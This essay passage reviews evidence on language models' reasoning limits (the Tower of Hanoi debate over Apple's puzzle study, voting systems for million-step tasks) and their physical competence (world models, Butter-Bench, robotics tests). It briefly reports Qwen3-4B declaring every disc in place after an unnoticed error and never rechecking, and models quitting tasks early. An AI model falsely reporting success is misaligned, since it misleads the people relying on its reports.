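The thresholds varied between models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a single illegal move counted as failure. On small puzzles, models without lengthy reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning helped on medium puzzles, and all the models failed on the largest. Past the size at which their accuracy collapsed, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they were well under their length limits.

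Shojaee and colleagues then put a solution procedure for Hanoi and Checker Jumping into the prompt, and the models failed at about the same sizes as before. Only the Hanoi result tests whether the models can follow a procedure, which should be much easier than inventing one, because the Hanoi procedure determines every move. The Checker Jumping procedure is to try every possible move and back up when stuck, so the model still has to search for a solution. Even in Hanoi, the model has to keep track of several unfinished subtasks nested inside one another.

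### Output limits and impossible crossings

Lawsen (2025) published the quickest reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, and credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, and Apple had marked models wrong for failing to solve those cases.

The other main complaint was about the length of the solutions. At roughly 10 tokens per move, a model with 64,000 tokens can write out the solution for 12 discs but not for 13. Accuracy collapsed with far fewer discs, so Lawsen argued that models were choosing to stop early. One had written "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs, several models nearly always wrote a correct one, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

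Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible river-crossing puzzles and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs, but kept their conclusion. Stopping early doesn't explain an illegal move, and with eight discs the first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. They also answered that programs for Hanoi are probably in the training data, so writing one is weak evidence of reasoning.

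*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In River Crossing, the model had little trouble taking three pairs across in a two-person boat, an 11-move problem that most of the models Apple tested had failed. It also reliably took 100 pairs across in a four-person boat, which requires nearly 200 moves but only the idea of keeping one pair in the boat as ferrymen. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a three-person boat, where few valid routes exist. So River Crossing exposed a weakness in particular models, and the number of moves was a poor guide to the puzzle's difficulty.

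The Hanoi results were worse for the models' defenders. The researchers asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position, so output length couldn't explain a failure. Gemini still failed once there were about eight discs. It often couldn't work out the next move from a position partway through the solution, which a person who understands the puzzle can do.

### A missing method or small slips?

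Suppose a model has the right method for solving the Tower of Hanoi and makes each move correctly 99.99% of the time. Its chance of finishing without an error is about 90% with 10 discs, which take 1,023 moves (0.9999^1,023), and about 4% with 15 discs, which take 32,767 moves (0.9999^32,767). A collapse in accuracy on longer puzzles therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the method, since a constant, tiny error rate per move can also cause it.

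The same arithmetic can also count against slips as an explanation. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had made its first mistake around move 45 because of a constant slip rate, that rate would be about 1 in 45. The model would then have solved the 31-move puzzle with five discs only about half the time, but its accuracy there was nearly perfect. So its error rate per move must have increased with the size of the puzzle, though not smoothly, since it sometimes got past move 100 with 10 discs but failed before move 50 with 12.

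*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) offers an explanation. Even when models had the whole plan, their accuracy per step fell as the steps went on, partly because models make more mistakes when their own earlier mistakes are in the context window. Reasoning before each answer reduced this effect. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives the example of a small model, Qwen3-4B, attempting a seven-disc puzzle that needs 127 moves. It made a mistake at move 23, kept going, and wrote at move 63 that every disc was in place.

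Retests from 2026 haven't settled why models fail at these puzzles. *A model of errors in transformers* kept the Tower of Hanoi at 10 discs, shuffled the disc labels so that a memorised solution wouldn't work, and varied the number of moves requested. Accuracy fell along the curve predicted for accumulated random errors. This design is better than Apple's because it changes the length of the answer without changing the puzzle. But *LEAD* (2026), which supplied the best strategy for Hanoi and Checker Jumping, found that errors cluster on a few hard steps, which random errors wouldn't do.

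*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) tested arithmetic procedures and found accuracy about 43 percentage points lower with 95 steps than with 5. Models that gave a wrong first answer almost never corrected it. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extended Apple's approach to nine kinds of puzzle and to newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. It argues that the models have limits, but it attributes their failures on Tower of Hanoi to small errors that compound as the solution gets longer. That explanation supports the view that models make slips as much as the view that they lack a method.

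All of these tests predate GPT-6 Astra. It would cost little to ask Astra for all 1,023 moves without tools, shuffling the labels and repeating the test a few dozen times.

### A million moves without an error

If slips are the problem, engineers know how to deal with them. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used gpt-4.1-mini to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves.

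They used a separate call to the model for each move. The prompt contained the current position, the previous move and a simple rule: if the previous move didn't move the smallest disc, move that disc one peg along, and otherwise make the only legal move of another disc. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, which the software passed to the next call. The software called the model at least three times per move and accepted an answer once it had been returned three more times than any other. It discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, because these were more often wrong.

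If each vote is right with probability p, the winner needs a lead of k votes, and the task has s steps, the chance of a perfect run is at least:

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

If p is 99.9%, taking a single answer per move leaves almost no chance of finishing. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to about 35%, and a lead of three raises it to about 99.9%. The formula assumes that errors are independent, which was nearly but not entirely true. At move 10,241 the model kept misreading which disc was on top of a peg, and the right answer needed 18 votes to win. If a model got some move wrong more often than right, voting would make the error more likely.

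When the model handled one move at a time, its error rate stayed about the same however many discs there were. This is the strongest evidence that the model's collapse on the Tower of Hanoi comes from losing track of the position during a long answer. A person playing with real discs doesn't have this problem, because the pegs show the position.

Much of the credit belongs to the system. Critics say that models can do the steps but not combine them, and here ordinary software combined them. Letting software keep track of the position is reasonable, but the prompt also supplied the strategy, which is the part that takes insight. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they set out to test only execution, and note that models usually suggest the same strategy when nobody supplies one.

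The multiplication system that handled six-digit numbers comes closer to meeting the critics' objection, because the model itself proposed and voted on how to split each problem and how to combine the partial results. The experiment was preliminary, and multiplication is easy to split. Nobody knows how much ordinary work can be split into steps small enough for a model to get each one right most of the time.

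*The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (2025) is more pessimistic. It tested whether models could follow a table of rules that moves a system from one state to the next. Larger models did better on short runs but still broke down on long ones, and the paper concludes that size alone may not produce real procedural competence. That is a good reason not to wait for bigger models to solve the problem, but it doesn't rule out solving it with checks.

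### Human adaptiveness and a computer's reliability

People make mistakes at Hanoi too, but Gary Marcus doesn't think this excuses a model that fails at it. In his *Guardian* column on the Apple paper, *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do*, he accepts that many people fail with eight discs, but replies that this is why we invented computers. He argues that AGI should combine "human adaptiveness with computational brute force and reliability", and that we don't want one that forgets to carry the one just because people sometimes do.

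That is reasonable to want from a machine, but it is a stricter standard than the one Marcus signed four months later with Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires the abilities of a well-educated adult. By the later standard, a mistake in a list of 255 moves is at most a narrow shortfall.

Even the stricter requirement doesn't exclude a language model that can run programs, because once the model has written a correct program, the computer carries out the steps reliably. Shojaee and colleagues object that a student who uses software in an integration exam hasn't shown that she understands integration. They are right about exams, and right that writing a well-known program for a well-known puzzle proves little. The objection is weaker when the puzzle is unfamiliar and the model has to work out what the program should do, as Astra did when it wrote its own route-finding program for a maze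 game.

However, a program helps only if the model uses it. Qwen3-4B had no tools, but it also never rechecked its moves before claiming success. When a model works unsupervised, failing to check is a more serious weakness than making the mistake.

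## Physical competence

In the Tower of Hanoi tests, a model only had to name each move. Moving a real disc between pegs is a different skill, and no language model can do it without a robot. Critics who count this against language models may mean that a general system must be able to act in the physical world, that it must understand that world even if it can't move anything in it, or that words have no meaning for a system that has never had a body. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true even if the others are false.

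### Must a general system be able to act?

Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI scheme covers only non-physical tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind, not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". They do test some knowledge of the physical world, such as what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete, or whether a short video shows something implausible. GPT-4 already had full marks for commonsense questions like the one about the bottle.

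In Steve Wozniak's coffee test, a robot has to enter a kitchen it has never seen, find the coffee, the machine and a mug, and make a cup. A system without arms fails automatically. But it is a good test of generality mainly because every kitchen is different, which has little to do with lifting the mug. A model that watched through a phone camera and talked a complete beginner through the job would show much of the same understanding.

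Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks use the example of Stephen Hawking to answer critics who say general intelligence requires a body. As Johnson reports, Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, much as a chatbot does. His paralysis didn't make him less intelligent, so they conclude that motor ability shouldn't be a requirement.

A critic can answer that Hawking had a working body until he developed motor neurone disease at about 21, after two decades of walking, pouring and catching things, which no language model has done. That is a fair point, but a critic who makes it can no longer claim that a general system must be able to act. If Hawking qualifies because of what he learned through his body, a system that gained the same knowledge some other way should qualify too. Children who are severely paralysed from birth and still learn to talk and reason are a better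 example than Hawking, because they never had the use of their limbs. But they can see, hear and feel, so they don't show that text alone is enough.

### Why easy tasks are hard for machines

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make a computer play draughts like an adult than to make it see and move like a one-year-old. This is now called Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution has refined animals' ability to see and move over hundreds of millions of years, so these skills feel effortless to us, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard.

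Benjie Holson, a roboticist interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, gives the example of making tea. Language models could list the steps two or three years ago, but picking up the teapot and filling it is the hard part. Training data is one likely reason, since people have written many recipes for tea but hardly anyone has described how firmly to grip the handle.

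Speed is another obstacle. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Claude plays robotics* that controlling a legged robot's joints in real time takes about 83 decisions a second. A current model makes one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, even without lengthy reasoning. People would also fail if they had to balance by deliberate thought, but their nervous systems make most of the corrections without their noticing.

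### LeCun's case for world models

Yann LeCun makes the best-known argument that a system must understand the physical world. He left Meta to found AMI Labs, which has raised about a billion dollars to build an alternative to language models, so he has a financial as well as a scientific stake in the argument. At a Paris conference in July 2026, he pointed out that there are still no household robots and that no machine matches a ten-year-old or a house cat (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

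He argues that to plan, a system has to predict what each possible action would lead to. He calls a system that can do this a world model, and told an audience at Brown that such a model "can use that for planning" (Brown University, 2026). He thinks language models can't make such predictions about the physical world, because text contains too little information about it.

He supports this by estimating how much data children receive. According to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, he puts all public internet text at about 10^14 bytes, roughly the visual information a child takes in by the age of four. If the child is awake for 11 hours a day, that is about 1.7 million bytes a second. At that rate, an hour spent looking at a blank ceiling would count as six billion bytes, so byte counts are a poor guide to how much a child learns. Children born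 blind receive almost none of this data and still grow up generally intelligent. If their other senses supply what they need, the amount of data can't be what matters.

In January 2026, LeCun also contrasted the few hours a 17-year-old needs to learn to drive with the millions of hours of data that developers of self-driving cars had used without producing a car that could drive everywhere (The Indian Express' *‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun calls AGI overrated*). But the teenager has already spent 17 years watching things move. LeCun would agree, since he wants to give machines that background knowledge.

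LeCun's example of a pen is less convincing. DCNews' *Modelele actuale de AI „nu sunt inteligente*, a Romanian report on his BBC interview, describes him standing a pen on its tip. A small child knows it will fall if he lets go, but nobody can say in which direction. LeCun says a language model would give a single prediction, probably a wrong one. But a language model gives a probability to every possible next word, and it can easily write that the pen will fall in an unpredictable direction. The problem is more serious for a system that has to predict the next video frame. If it must produce one image, it may blend the possible falls into a blur.

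AMI's design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), avoids this by predicting a compact description of the scene instead of the image. The description can leave out details that nobody could predict, such as the direction of the fall. To plan, a robot can then look for the actions a that make this quantity smallest:

distance( P(E(now), a), E(goal) )

E turns a camera image into a description, and P predicts the description that would follow from a robot's actions. If the goal is a picture of a cup on a shelf, the robot simulates sequences of movements with the model and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to that picture.

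Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* (2025) quotes the abstract of a paper about V-JEPA 2, a world model. After learning from a large amount of internet video, V-JEPA 2 trained on less than 62 hours of robot video. It then used robot arms to pick up and place objects in two laboratories that weren't in its training data, without any training for those tasks. This is good evidence that a world model can learn useful physics from video, but it doesn't show that language models can't.

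Researchers can test physical understanding without a robot by adapting the puppet shows that psychologists use with babies. They show a system two clips, for example one in which a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out again and one in which it vanishes, and check whether the system treats the impossible clip as more surprising. Since the test requires no movement, lacking a body does not excuse failure. Hendrycks and colleagues include a similar task about implausible videos, but it is only a small part of their visual score.

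The comparison with cats shows that robots are behind, but not that language models lack general intelligence, since nobody considers cats generally intelligent. LeCun doesn't consider humans general either, and calls them "extremely specialised". Gamble reports in *AI for the Real World* that he prefers the term "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" to "AGI". He told her that the true property of intelligence is solving new problems without training for them. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games count in its favour by that standard, and the games don't require a body.

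### Passing the butter

A robot may fail at a chore because of clumsy hands or poor judgement. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) rules out the first cause by using a robot with no hands. Andon Labs, which also built the vending simulation, put language models in charge of a small wheeled robot with a camera and a map, and asked them to deliver butter in an office. The models could tell the robot to drive, turn, take a photo, go to a point on the map or send someone a message. Each model attempted six tasks, five times each. Three people who knew neither the tasks nor the building steered the same robot through a web page, with the same tools.

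| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Work out which bag holds the butter | 40% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Notice that the user has moved | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the user has taken the butter | 20% | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Make the whole delivery | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
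| Average | 40% | 37% | 30% | 95% |

The models often got lost. Claude Opus 4.1 suspected the right bag, turned to get a better view, turned back too far, and gave up with the words "I'm lost!" Models planning a long route picked points in a straight line towards the target, ignoring the walls. Sharrock and colleagues put Opus's 60% score on that task down to luck, because its failed attempts happened to carry the robot round a corner. *LLM robots can't pass butter*, Andon Labs' post about the experiment, attributes the poor results largely to weak spatial intelligence.

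Some of the failures had little to do with spatial reasoning. Grok 4 announced the delivery and drove back to its charger six seconds later. Leaving too early is a social mistake that a line in the instructions might fix, and the human score of 67% suggests that one of the three people made it too. Models also drove the robot down stairs until the researchers told them it had wheels, whereas people know what their own bodies can do without being told.

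Gemini ER 1.5, which Google had trained further for robotics, averaged 27%, less than the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro. All these models are from 2025, so the gap between 40% and 95% is weak evidence about Astra. But the people used the same robot and controls, so the gap is good evidence that the models of that time lacked something besides a body.

### Robots in 2026

Berman and colleagues, who published with Anthropic in July 2026, tested newer models, mainly versions of Claude, on simulated robots and one real four-legged robot. In some tests the model set the forces on the joints itself. In others it wrote a control program, trained a controller, or gave instructions to a controller that somebody else had trained. The researchers paused the simulation while the model thought, so slowness couldn't explain the failures.

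Models that controlled a robot's joints mostly failed. No model got a humanoid robot to stand up from the floor even once. With a robot arm in a simulated kitchen, where a typical task was to put a plate on the stove, success rates ranged from 0% to 5.5%, and Claude Mythos Preview did best. Its success rate on ten of the tasks rose from 6% to 32% when it was given a pointer it could move over the camera image to read off what was there and how far away it was. So part of the problem was not knowing exactly where things were.

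The arm did much better with MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot movements. A language model supervised MolmoAct and could accept, change or replace each movement it proposed. On the standard 40 tasks, every language model did worse as a supervisor than MolmoAct did alone. Mythos Preview intervened too often and did worse than two older Claude models. Supervision helped only on three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do alone. Mythos Preview solved a significant portion of these.

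Vision-language-action models have improved quickly. In September 2025 Holson published 15 household challenges for humanoid robots, from opening a door with a round knob to buttoning a dress shirt and hanging it up. He expected the hardest to take a year or more. Scientific American reports that within months the company Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of the 15 with a robot that washed windows, spread peanut butter and used a dog-waste bag. The robot had no sense of touch and relied entirely on cameras. To teach such a robot a task, a person steers it through the motions hundreds of times and engineers train a model on the recordings.

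Holson now thinks home robots are at least six years away; he used to say at least 15. He warns that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make the same robot fail, and that each step towards generality seems to take about ten times as much data. He also notes that Waymo's cars were driving on roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride in one until 2024.

These results partly support LeCun and partly count against him. A ten-year-old doesn't need hundreds of demonstrations to put away a plate. But Holson explains that the networks behind these robots use the same basic design as language models and often start from models trained on text and images, so they have already learned what a teapot is for. Learning from text seems to give a robot a useful start, even if LeCun is right that it isn't enough.

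### Do words need a body?

A dictionary defines every word with other words, so someone who understood none of them could never learn from it what "wet" means. Philosophers call the question of how words connect to things the symbol grounding problem, and some critics think only a body can make the connection.

*Towards General Embodied Intelligence* (Yuan, Huang et al., 2025) claims that language models work purely with language and have no grounded understanding of the physical world. But the survey also describes models that take images, video and speech as input. A model that has learned to match "wet" to pictures of puddles has at least a thin connection between the word and the world. If pictures can ground words, a body isn't necessary for grounding.

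Berman and colleagues replaced the robot's camera images with detailed written descriptions from another model. Older Claude models did better with the descriptions, which suggests that they got little from the images. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse, so they were using something in the images that the descriptions left out. The differences were small, but they are what you'd expect if models are becoming less dependent on text.

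The survey's more practical version of the problem is that models struggle to turn instructions into movements, a deficit the robot tests measure. In the philosophical version, a model could do everything right and its words would still mean nothing. This version may be a good reason to deny that models understand, but because it predicts no failure, it can't exclude them from a tier that ranks systems by what they can do.

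### Would a robot body change a model's tier?

A system doesn't need a body to reach a tier defined by non-physical tasks, but it might need one to meet the standard in OpenAI's charter, which is to outperform people at most economically valuable work. If, for illustration, 40% of such work needed hands, a system that outperformed people at all the rest would reach 60%, which is most of it. A system that outperformed them at only two-thirds of the rest would reach 40% and need a body to get further.

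If a definition requires physical tasks, evaluators have to decide what counts as the system. A language model connected to MolmoAct can put a plate on a stove, but MolmoAct does that better by itself, so the skill isn't the language model's. If the two made coffee together in an unfamiliar kitchen, the combined system, not the language model, would pass Wozniak's test. Berman and colleagues found that a model's score depended as much on the robot and the type of control as on the model, so "Claude can control robots" means little without those details.

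Some of these failures would count even under definitions of general intelligence that exclude physical skills. Hendrycks and colleagues' tests of working memory include keeping track of one's location in an environment. When Berman and colleagues had models walk the four-legged robot once round an office corridor using only its camera, every model failed, whatever help the researchers tried. The robot could walk well, but the models missed turnings or acted as if they had turned when they hadn't, and often went the wrong way.

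That looks like a mental deficit, but the robot's camera may also make the corridor hard to follow. We could test this by having people who don't know the building steer the same robot from the same pictures. The three people in Butter-Bench did something similar and hardly ever failed, so most people would probably get round the corridor.
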